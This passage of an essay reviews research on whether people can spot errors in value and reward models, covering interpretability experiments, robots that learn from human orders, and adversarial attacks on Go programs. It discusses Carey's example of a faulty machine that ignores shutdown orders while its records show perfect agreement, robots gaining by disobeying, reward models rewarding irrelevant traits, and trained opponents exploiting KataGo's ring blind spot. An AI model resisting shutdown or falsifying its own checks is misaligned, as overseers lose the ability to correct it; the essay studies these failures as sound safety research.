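How much is too much also depends on where someone uses the model. Suppose that 300 measurements lie evenly along a range and that the truth curves gently away from the fitted straight line. Nowhere in the range is the line off by more than two-thirds of the typical scatter. A curve of this strength scores about 2.6 on Li and colleagues' scale, so the RESET test would probably catch it and a panel of viewers would probably not. Within the range this hardly matters. But if the curve continues, then at a point ten times as far from the centre as the data reach, the line is off by about 100 times the typical scatter. (The numbers are invented, but any gentle bend of this kind grows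 with the square of the distance.)

Searching for the outcome its value model ranks highest can lead a machine far outside the data, which is where the straight line led the tea machine. People who overlook small misfits are therefore poorly suited to checking how well a value model fits. This matters less when they check its conclusions, because an error as large as the tea machine's would be obvious to anyone who knew the subject.

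In *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (2013), Majumder, Hofmann and Cook asked viewers which of 20 scatterplots had the steepest slope, and compared their answers with a standard t-test of whether one quantity depends on another. According to Li and colleagues, the viewers and the test had similar power on clean data, but the viewers did much better when contamination broke the test's assumptions. This is evidence that human judgement holds up when data are bad, but it doesn't show that people are good at finding structural errors, because the viewers were looking for a relationship rather than judging a model.

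Li and colleagues expect that a computer vision model will eventually replace the people who read residual plots, because human viewers are slow and cost money. That would partly automate the homunculus that Gelman and Shalizi could not see how to replace. However, the model would only judge shapes, without using outside knowledge such as the fact that tea at 95°C scalds.

### Showing people how a price model works

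The participants in four experiments on apartment prices did have outside knowledge. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Most participants had help from a statistical model. Everyone could see eight facts about each apartment, such as the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some people had a model that used all eight facts, and others had one that used only two. Some also saw how the model worked, while others saw only its predicted price.

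The two-fact model was simple:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model explained 82% of the variation in prices, but it contained a structural error. It added the same amount for every bathroom, although a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. A real 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the model predicted $1.19 million, 83% too high. The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. They showed people these two apartments last, after ten ordinary ones, and measured how far people's own estimates differed from the model's.

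In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the model's workings could see the $350,000 per bathroom, yet they stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw a black box. The researchers found no significant difference for the two-bathroom apartment. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American homes, gave the same results.

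A comparison group who never saw a model gave lower estimates for both odd apartments than people who did, and came closer to the real price of the two-bathroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's figure served as an anchor, pulling people's estimates towards it.

The model helped on ordinary apartments, but on average people's adjustments made its price less accurate. They corrected too little where the model was badly wrong and too much where it was roughly right. The experiment measured the size of people's corrections, not whether they flagged an error, so it doesn't give a hit rate. But a critic with a veto could fail in both of these ways.

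The third experiment asked 1,000 participants to estimate every price before they knew that a model existed, and then let them revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's workings corrected it about as much as people who saw a black box. Forming their own view first may have made them notice the extra bathrooms. Similarly, *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024) reports that people working with scatterplots were more accurate when they fitted a line to the points themselves than when they judged whether a line already on the plot was right.

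In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model more, and seeing the model's workings was no longer a disadvantage. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the workings again did worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest that a second program could detect unusual cases and issue the warning. That might work for room counts, but for a value model the program would need to recognise which cases are unusual in a way that matters, which is much of the human critic's job.

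The participants were members of the public who did short paid tasks online, and many may have known little about New York apartments or had little reason to try hard. The researchers found the error easily. They saw from the model's coefficients that it gave extra bathrooms far too much weight, and they invented apartments to exploit this. They also say that a black box would have been harder to examine in this way. The display therefore helped people who were deliberately looking for a weakness, although it hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another.

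### False cues that nobody has mentioned

A neural network has no short formula to display, so researchers have built tools that try to explain its answers after the fact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether these tools expose a model that depends on a false cue. They trained image classifiers on pictures with an added tag, striped pattern or blurred background that always appeared with the same answer. In a set of X-rays of children's hands, for instance, every image in the "pre-puberty" group had a hospital's tag, so a network could identify the group by the tag without using the bones.

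This is not strictly a structural error, because a network of the same form could learn to ignore the tag from better data. But more X-rays with the same tags wouldn't help, and they can't be used by the network to detect that it has learned the wrong thing.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate classifiers of dog breeds. Some classifiers were sound and some relied on a false cue. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group that there might be false cues and told the other nothing. Some people saw a heat map of the pixels that affected the answer most. Others saw a measure of how much the answer depended on particular concepts, such as floppy ears, or the training pictures that had most influenced it. A control group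 saw only the classifier's answers. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, group not told | Sound model, group told | Faulty model, group not told | Faulty model, group told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept measure led people to reject a faulty model, and only when they already knew about the possible cues. The ratings are slightly more encouraging. Among people who had not been told about the cues, those given an explanation rated the faulty model 3, compared with 4 in the control group, so the explanations made them less confident in it. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily use a model that its reviewers felt neutral about.

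The warning alone did not help. People who were warned about false cues but saw no explanation rated the sound model 3 and the faulty one 4. The message about apartments had worked better, probably because it appeared next to the odd apartment and described what was odd about it.

Heat maps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means the two are identical. With the simplest kind of heat map, models of the hand X-rays that relied on the tag scored 0.65, but models that ignored it still scored 0.56. For the dogs, models that ignored the tag scored higher (0.76) than models that relied on it (0.71). Someone who looked at these maps might well conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. The concept measure was less prone to this error, but its user has to think of hospital tags, collect pictures that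 contain them, and test whether the model responds to them. Neither the heat maps nor the concept measure reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that explanations fail this generally. It proposes a common way to score explanation methods on unknown false cues, and argues that some methods may be effective. A good score would mean that an explanation contains the evidence, but a person would still have to notice that evidence.

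Needing to know the cue beforehand seriously limits a critic of a value model. She could ask whether the machine gives weight to smiles, money, or what people say under pressure, but she would learn only about the things she thought to ask about. Hibbard's critics instead found the flaw in his proposal by asking what a powerful machine would do with it.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case in which doctors found a false cue they had no reason to suspect, because it appeared in a model's readable rules. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another system, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers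 a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors recognised this as absurd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could also explain how the pattern got into the data. Hospitals often sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, although it was more accurate, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

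The rule was correct as a prediction, because asthmatic patients in the data really did survive more often. Neither a lineup of residual plots nor a test on held-out patients from the same hospitals would have revealed a problem. The rule failed only as a guide to action, since acting on it would have removed the treatment that made it true. This makes it the closest of these cases to an error in a value model. Steinhardt and Evans's algorithm misjudged Alice in a similar way because it didn't model the reasons for her behavior, whereas the doctors could explain why their patients survived.

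The doctors also had an easier task than the people who priced apartments. They judged a single claim in their own field, the asthma rule, which contradicted something they already knew. The model's figure of $350,000 per bathroom was just as easy to read, but participants saw it as one number among several while they were trying to estimate a price. No experiment has compared these two situations directly, so this explanation for the different results is plausible but untested.

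The asthma rule is also only one case of successful detection, and it became famous because someone caught it. Caruana and colleagues' account doesn't include how many bad rules doctors read and accepted, or how many sound but surprising ones they would have rejected. Without those counts, we can't calculate a hit rate or false-alarm rate, so the case can't outweigh the experiments that do measure detection.

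Those experiments may still underestimate people as critics of a value model, because most people know far more about what they want than about residual plots or Manhattan property. In another way they overestimate people, because the researchers had planted the errors or knew about them, and so could say afterwards who was right. Human values have no equivalent of a recorded sale price to check against, and if a person and a value model disagree, further data of the same kind may not settle which is mistaken.

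Even a mediocre critic can be worth listening to when errors do serious harm. Suppose people judged a value model only as well as Li and colleagues' panels judged curvature, with a hit rate of 0.32 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. In the earlier invented example, 2% of proposals are harmful, and each does 100 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If a sound proposal's benefit counts as 1, a veto would prevent 0.64 of harm per proposal and lose about 0.05 of benefit. People would be right to keep the veto if they ran the machine, but the average proposal would still be worth about −0.43, so it would be better to leave the machine switched off.

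## Robots that test their reward models against human orders

People can also supply evidence against a value model without looking at it, by giving a robot orders or pushing its arm aside. If the model fits these actions poorly, it may be wrong. The robot tests the fit itself, as in an automated posterior predictive check. Researchers have tried this mostly in simulations and on robot arms with a few reward features, where they know what the person wants and can tell when the robot gets it wrong.

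### When a robot does better by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and may carry it out or do something else. The robot's goal is the outcome the person wants, but only she knows what that is. An action's value to her is a weighted sum of its features. The robot is given the features and has to learn the weights from her orders. She sometimes makes mistakes, but she orders better actions more often. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and a larger β means she makes more mistakes.

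An obedient robot gets exactly the value of the orders it follows, including the mistaken ones. A robot that estimates the weights and then takes the best action by its own estimate can do better, because one-off mistakes average out over many orders. The researchers call the difference the autonomy advantage. They prove that if the robot's model is right and it updates correctly, the advantage is never negative on average, and that pure obedience is the best policy only if the person never errs. The advantage comes entirely from disobeying. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that were already the best available. The orders gradually remove the uncertainty that makes a robot defer in the off-switch game.

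In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions with ten features, and β was 2. It used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable. Its advantage rose towards the highest possible value while its obedience fell. When the person made more errors, the robot eventually gained more but took longer to do so, because her orders were also poorer evidence.

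The results were different when the robot had the wrong features. Extra, irrelevant features did little harm. They made the robot more obedient than the right model would have, but it still reached the full advantage after enough orders because it could learn to give them no weight. A robot that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed too little. Its advantage could turn negative, meaning that a robot that simply followed orders would have served people better. This is a structural error, so more orders only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong weights. An error about β does no such damage to this robot, because misjudging how error-prone a person is scales all the estimated weights together and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

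### The first ten orders

A robot may be able to notice from a person's orders that its reward model lacks a feature. Suppose the model has two features, and the three available actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. If the two weights add up to more than zero, the third action is best, and if they add up to less, the first is. The second can at most tie, so an order to take it suggests that the person cares about something outside the model.

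Milli and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to test its reward model against human orders. The robot begins by obeying a fixed number of orders. It fits weights to each order separately and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action. If they would have for nearly all of the orders, the robot starts to act on its own judgement. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with the complete set did equally well either way.

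The errors the test can detect depend on how many features the robot has, as well as on whether they are the right ones. With a single feature, only the actions that score highest and lowest on it can be best. If there are ten actions and the orders have nothing to do with that feature, the robot can account for about two orders in ten, and the test will almost certainly expose the error. But with nine or more features and ten actions generated at random, as in the simulations, every action is best under some set of weights. The robot can then account for every order and will pass the test, even if people care only about a feature it lacks. Milli and colleagues sensibly recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, which makes a missing feature less likely but also weakens their test.

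A small model can fail the test even when it is correct. Suppose people care about one feature, with a weight of 1, and the robot knows about it. People as error-prone as those in the simulations would still order one of the eight middling actions about three times in four, and the robot could not explain those orders. The test therefore assumes that people rarely give such orders. Such a false alarm does fairly little harm, since the robot keeps obeying and only misses the advantage of sometimes disobeying.

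Ten orders may also miss a rare problem. The working paper *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a learner that can ask only a limited number of questions and receives feedback that is misleading only in a certain share of situations. If that share is 1%, ten randomly chosen orders have less than a 10% chance of including one such situation, and it takes about 300 to reach a 95% chance.

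### A machine that ignores a shutdown order

The proof that disobedience is beneficial assumes that the robot has the right formula for reward and only needs to learn the weights. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when the formula may contain a programmer's error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The true value of the risky action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error and computes 2 + 52θ.

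| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine computes it | 2 | 54 |

A sound machine can learn θ from the person's orders and choose well. The faulty machine rates the risky action higher whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the person can press after the machine has set out on the risky course but before it does any harm. Shutting down is worth 0, and if θ is 1 the faulty machine expects 54 from carrying on, so it ignores the order. This happens in 5% of cases and loses people 50 each time, which lowers the average by 2.5. At best, the other cases add 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so people lose at least 1.05 on average by using the machine.

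Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. Suppose the formula is right but the machine assigns zero probability to θ = 1. It then calculates an expected value of 2 for the risky action whatever the person orders, and it can only interpret a shutdown order as a mistake.

Programmers could instead hard-code the machine to stop on command. The person can then order the safe action and press the button if the machine takes the risk anyway. This yields 1 with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The hard-coded stop helps only if the machine has to pass through a state where the button works. In another version of the game, the faulty machine takes a route that avoids that state. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. If the reward is large, even a sound machine shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what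 the machine would have earned by carrying on, a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make the machine avoid it.

The test on early orders would catch this sign error if the choice came up repeatedly. When θ is 1, the person orders the safe action, but under the faulty formula no value of θ makes that action best. The machine could not account for the first order, so it would keep obeying. Carey accepts that the test can stop a machine from acting on a bad plan, but only if the machinery that carries out the test is sound.

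His counterexample is a machine that confuses two actions. A person repeatedly chooses the better one, but the machine records both as the same action, and whenever it decides to perform that action, it performs the worse one. Its records show that it predicted every order correctly, so it passes the test, takes over, and does the wrong thing from then on. If the better action was shutting down, it will ignore every shutdown order and still record perfect agreement with people.

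Any check that a machine runs on itself has this weakness, because it relies on the machine's own record of what people ordered. A person watching would see immediately that the machine had not stopped, but could stop it only if the off switch worked without the machine's cooperation. Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't design one. The module would still have to recognise the order, but that is much less to get right than an entire value model.

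### A push that makes no sense

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a related check for a robot arm that learns from physical corrections. Suppose the arm carries a cup too close to a woman and she pushes it away. If the robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, it may detect only that her push also lowered the cup a little, and infer that she wants cups carried low. Standard methods make this error because they choose the best available hypothesis, however poor it is.

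The check measures wasted effort. Let u be the push, and let u* be the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The robot's confidence that it can interpret the push is

c = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down, so she wastes little effort and c is high. Someone who pushes sideways and happens to lower the cup has wasted most of her effort, so c is low. To take invented numbers, let k be 7 and ‖u‖² be 10. If ‖u*‖² is 9.5, the confidence is 7, and if ‖u*‖² is 1, it is about 0.4.

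The robot then updates its weights θ, which here measure how costly each feature is:

new θ = old θ − α · w · (Φ_after − Φ_before)

Φ holds the feature totals of the arm's planned path before and after the push, and α sets the size of the learning step. The factor w is the estimated probability that the push was about a feature in the robot's model. Ordinary methods fix w at 1. Bobu and colleagues calibrated w on pushes from 12 people they had told what to correct. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not.

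In the user study, 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. It carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the feature they had to correct. Each participant tried both the ordinary method and the new one without knowing how either worked. The new method kept the robot significantly closer to the desired path when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but not when it was present. People also reported less unintended learning with the new method, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). The questionnaires showed no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task as they wanted or seemed to understand them.

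A robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold it upright, so this method can at most stop it from learning the wrong lesson. The study also had only 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The researchers showed participants the path they were supposed to want, which made the errors measurable but meant the study didn't test people who are unsure what they want.

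*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to whole demonstrations and found that the robot's confidence could be too low or too high. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people steered clear of the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was rightly low. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that people cared about the laptop.

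The opposite error occurred when people showed the robot how to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration looked like a poor fit because people lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once. The robot identified the feature clearly only after pooling all 12 demonstrations.

### A wrong model or a mistaken person

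The two methods differ in how the robot responds to an order its reward model can't explain. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might stop and ask or, if it is assisting someone up close, ignore the correction and continue. Ignoring a correction is reasonable if it was an accidental bump but dangerous if it was an order to stop. Obeying an order and learning from it are separate decisions, so a robot can stop on command without inferring anything about what people want.

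A surprising order may mean that the value model is wrong or that the person made a mistake. Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong assumption about how people act. Repeated surprising orders help tell a faulty model from human error if people's mistakes are random. As an invented example, suppose a designer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a structural error. People's mistakes make 5% of orders inexplicable under a sound model, and half are inexplicable under a faulty one. One inexplicable order raises the probability of a structural error to about 34%, and three in a row raise it to 98%.

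But people often repeat the same mistake. Alice, an example from Steinhardt and Evans, procrastinates on every paper, and watching her write more of them won't show whether this is a mistake or a preference. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises the theoretical limits. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to work out both what people want and how they err from their behaviour alone. Later work found that in some settings even a tiny error in the assumptions about how people act can badly distort the estimate of what they want.

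Stricter assumptions can hide the problem. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives the example of learning to drive safely from an expert. If the learner assumes that the expert drives perfectly, fewer reward functions fit the expert's driving than if it allows for mistakes. This reduces the uncertainty the learner can measure, but increases the risk that its assumption is false, which it can't measure.

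Telling the two explanations apart requires changing the situation. A different starting position can show whether people are avoiding the laptop or protecting themselves. Another way is to show the person what her order would lead to and ask again. If she withdraws the order, she probably gave it by mistake. If she repeats it, that is stronger evidence against the model, though she may still be wrong about the consequences.

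Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, automate a question of this kind. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup several times, passing a laptop at widely varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The demonstrations look the same either way. The robot measures how much each feature, such as distance from the laptop, varies across the demonstrations, and compares the result with simulations in which a demonstrator does or doesn't attend to that feature. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. If the distances still vary widely, she probably doesn't care about the laptop. In a simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the robot learned people's preferences significantly better by asking these questions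 than by asking random ones or collecting more demonstrations.

Demonstrating the task again is hard for someone who struggled the first time, so in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot show people two paths and ask which they prefer. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the features they neglected, and asks about the neglected features. In simulation, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

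Both methods start from a list of candidate features and use a language model to filter out irrelevant ones. They can show that the robot misread a feature on the list, but not that the list is missing one. In the second method, the robot may tell people which features to focus on and then assume that they ignored everything else. Someone who dislikes both paths for another reason can't express that by choosing between them.

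Developers of language models have a similar problem with reward models, the networks they train on human judgements to score a system's outputs. Bobu and colleagues warn that the more hypotheses a model can express, the more likely one of them is to explain any single correction. The reward models behind language models are far more flexible than a robot with three features, so developers learn even less from one surprising judgement. They therefore usually collect many judgements and count how often the reward model agrees. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the answer marked as better. Another benchmark, PPE, tests whether such measures predict how well a language model performs after training on the reward.

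Agreement before training can be misleading. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is something irrelevant that the training judgements happened to reward, and α is the share of the reward that tracks q. Suppose that s is a confident tone and α is 0.6. (These numbers are also invented.) A good answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.5 scores 0.68, and a poor one with q = 0.2 and s = 0 scores 0.12, so the reward model ranks them as people would. Training may then find an answer with q = 0.5 and s = 1, which scores 0.70 and beats the good one. Judgements of the first two answers would have raised no alarm. People would have to judge what the system produces after training, or examine a reconstruction of the reward that shaped it, which *IR³* (2026) tries to recover by comparing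 a language model's behaviour before and after training.

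## Go programs: an error amateurs could see and a good move experts doubted

When a person and a Go program disagree about a position, the rest of the game often shows who was right. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo from a policy network, which selects moves, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The value network doesn't model human values, but AlphaGo steers towards positions this network rates highly, much as a machine with a value model steers towards the outcomes its model ranks highest. In both cases, errors in the ratings lead to bad choices.

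### Circular groups

A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, badly misjudges the risk of capture when a group forms a ring. They trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early by passing. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and repeated the training, and the opponent then found the weakness involving rings.

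The opponent begins by placing a few stones that look almost certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones gradually join into a ring. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, winning the game even though KataGo was far ahead.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The opponent won all 1,048 games against a version that played straight from its network. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 possible continuations, or "visits", before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

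The opponent is not good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. Another researcher, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use its strategy by hand. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used rings to beat several other leading programs.

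The researchers also built pairs of positions that differed in only a few stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change didn't affect the best move or which groups could survive, but many versions of KataGo rated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself misleads the network.

It is less certain how easily amateurs would notice the danger. The novice's win doesn't settle this, because a weak opponent that expects KataGo's replies can lose without anyone noticing a ring. Beginners also make many defensive moves without knowing whether they need them, and some of these will save a threatened group by luck. The main evidence is the expert's analysis of a game in which KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189. The expert thought the saving moves would be trivial for any human at KataGo's usual level, and that someone who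 had played only a few months might also find them. This is credible, but it is one expert's opinion, not a measurement of how often amateurs find such moves.

### Why more search did not remove the error

A program with unlimited search could follow every continuation to the end of the game and would never make a mistake. More search helped KataGo, but only gradually. The opponent's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move and to 72% when it used ten million, in 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

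Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. With 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight. The search uses the same network to decide which continuations to explore and how good they are. If the network rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, the search has to look almost that far ahead to detect the danger.

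The opponent also learned to set its traps further ahead. KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it played with little search, and 8.4 moves before when it played with ten million visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

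### Attempted repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. He spent hours adding examples by hand, including pairs in which the same group had more room to escape in one position than in the other. The original attack soon stopped working against versions that used search. But with further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

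Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. A new attack with larger rings won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. They also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. An attack based on it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, but only when KataGo used much less search.

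For the next defense, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained separately, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The training therefore gave partial protection.

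The third repair was to change the kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They report that the mixed design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) is more robust but still vulnerable. They now suspect the training method, because a program that mostly plays copies of itself may seldom face a ring.

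To a human player, the new rings are hardly different from the old ones and no harder to defend against, because the same rule of capture applies to all of them. The programs learned to handle the rings in their training games without learning the rule well enough to handle others. A network of the same form can learn to handle any particular ring, so this isn't strictly a structural error. But ordinary training games did not remove the error, and examples that people chose removed only part of it. A value model might respond to correction in the same way. If people reject one alien conclusion and developers train the model on their answer, the model may stop reaching that conclusion but still reach very similar ones. A machine searching for the outcome its model ranks highest could find these without an opponent looking for them.

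The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to a 2026 version. Rare patterns have continued to cause errors in other programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a network that misjudged a problem containing two examples of *ishinoshita*, a tactic in which a player gives up stones and then plays in the space they leave. Its training data probably had too few examples of the tactic. Search eventually corrected the error. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a human success in ordinary competition, but a series win alone doesn't show that the weakness with rings persists.

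### Move 37

AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul in March 2016. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, was a shoulder hit, which is meant to restrain an opponent's stones before their influence grows. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. According to the South Korean newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun), people at first thought AlphaGo had made a mistake.

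AlphaGo also calculated that the move was unusual, with a probability of one in 10,000 that a human would play it. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech history of the match, explains that one network had learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in strong players' games. That network's figure measures how unusual a move is, not how good it is. Another network had learned to predict the winner from games that AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo used both networks in its search and chose the move despite the low probability that a human would play it.

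Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and he lost the game and later the match, four games to one. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw how the move connected with the black stones already on the board. Other experts came to agree with him. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the move proved decisive. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot recalls a 2023 paper in which Shin and colleagues found that creative moves by Go programs had led human players to improve.

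The case that the doubts about move 37 were a false alarm is good, but less clear than the case that KataGo misjudged its rings. When an opponent captures a ring, everyone can see that KataGo was wrong to rate it as safe. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was good, because a strong program can win after an ordinary move or even a poor one. Demis Hassabis praised the move as a new strategy on the tenth anniversary of the match, but he runs the company that built AlphaGo. A commentator who says that no human would play a move may not mean that it is bad.

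Lee's only win came in the fourth game, where he played a move, move 78, that AlphaGo had not expected. SMARTmania reports that AlphaGo had given this move the same odds of one in 10,000. AlphaGo had therefore rated both of the match's most famous moves as very unlikely, and experts came to admire both.

### Rules and a sense of good play

People who explained the rings applied the rule of capture to the stones on the board, and that rule is the same in familiar and unfamiliar positions. The commentators who doubted move 37 compared it with moves that good players usually make. A sense of good play comes from past games, so it is less reliable when a program plays in a way that nobody has before. This could explain why people were right about the rings and wrong about move 37.

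But a clear rule doesn't always make a judgement easy. The *ishinoshita* problem is hard even for experienced players, although it depends on the same rule of capture. They can't apply the rule until they have imagined a sequence of moves that is easy to miss. After KataGo's last chance to save its rings, they were typically six to eight moves from capture, while the effects of move 37 developed over the rest of the game. How far ahead people had to look may matter as much as whether they had a rule.

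A sense of good play can also be right. The expert on Wang's team correctly judged that KataGo's opponent was making poor moves from the start of the game. Fan Hui presumably used the same kind of judgement when he changed his mind about move 37. He had no rule that proved the move good, but he considered how it worked with the other stones, not just how unusual it was.

Experience might explain the two outcomes without reference to rules. Rings are very rare in ordinary games, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them. Move 37 required a judgement about much of the board, and AlphaGo had learned to make such judgements from millions of its own games, far more than any person could play. If this is right, people are useful critics where the machine has little relevant experience, but poor ones where it has much more than they do.

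Hindsight probably helped too. The expert studied games that KataGo had already lost, while the commentators had to judge move 37 before they knew the result. A fair comparison would show players a mix of sound and unsound judgements by a program without revealing the outcomes. It would vary whether a rule was enough to decide each one and how far ahead players needed to look.

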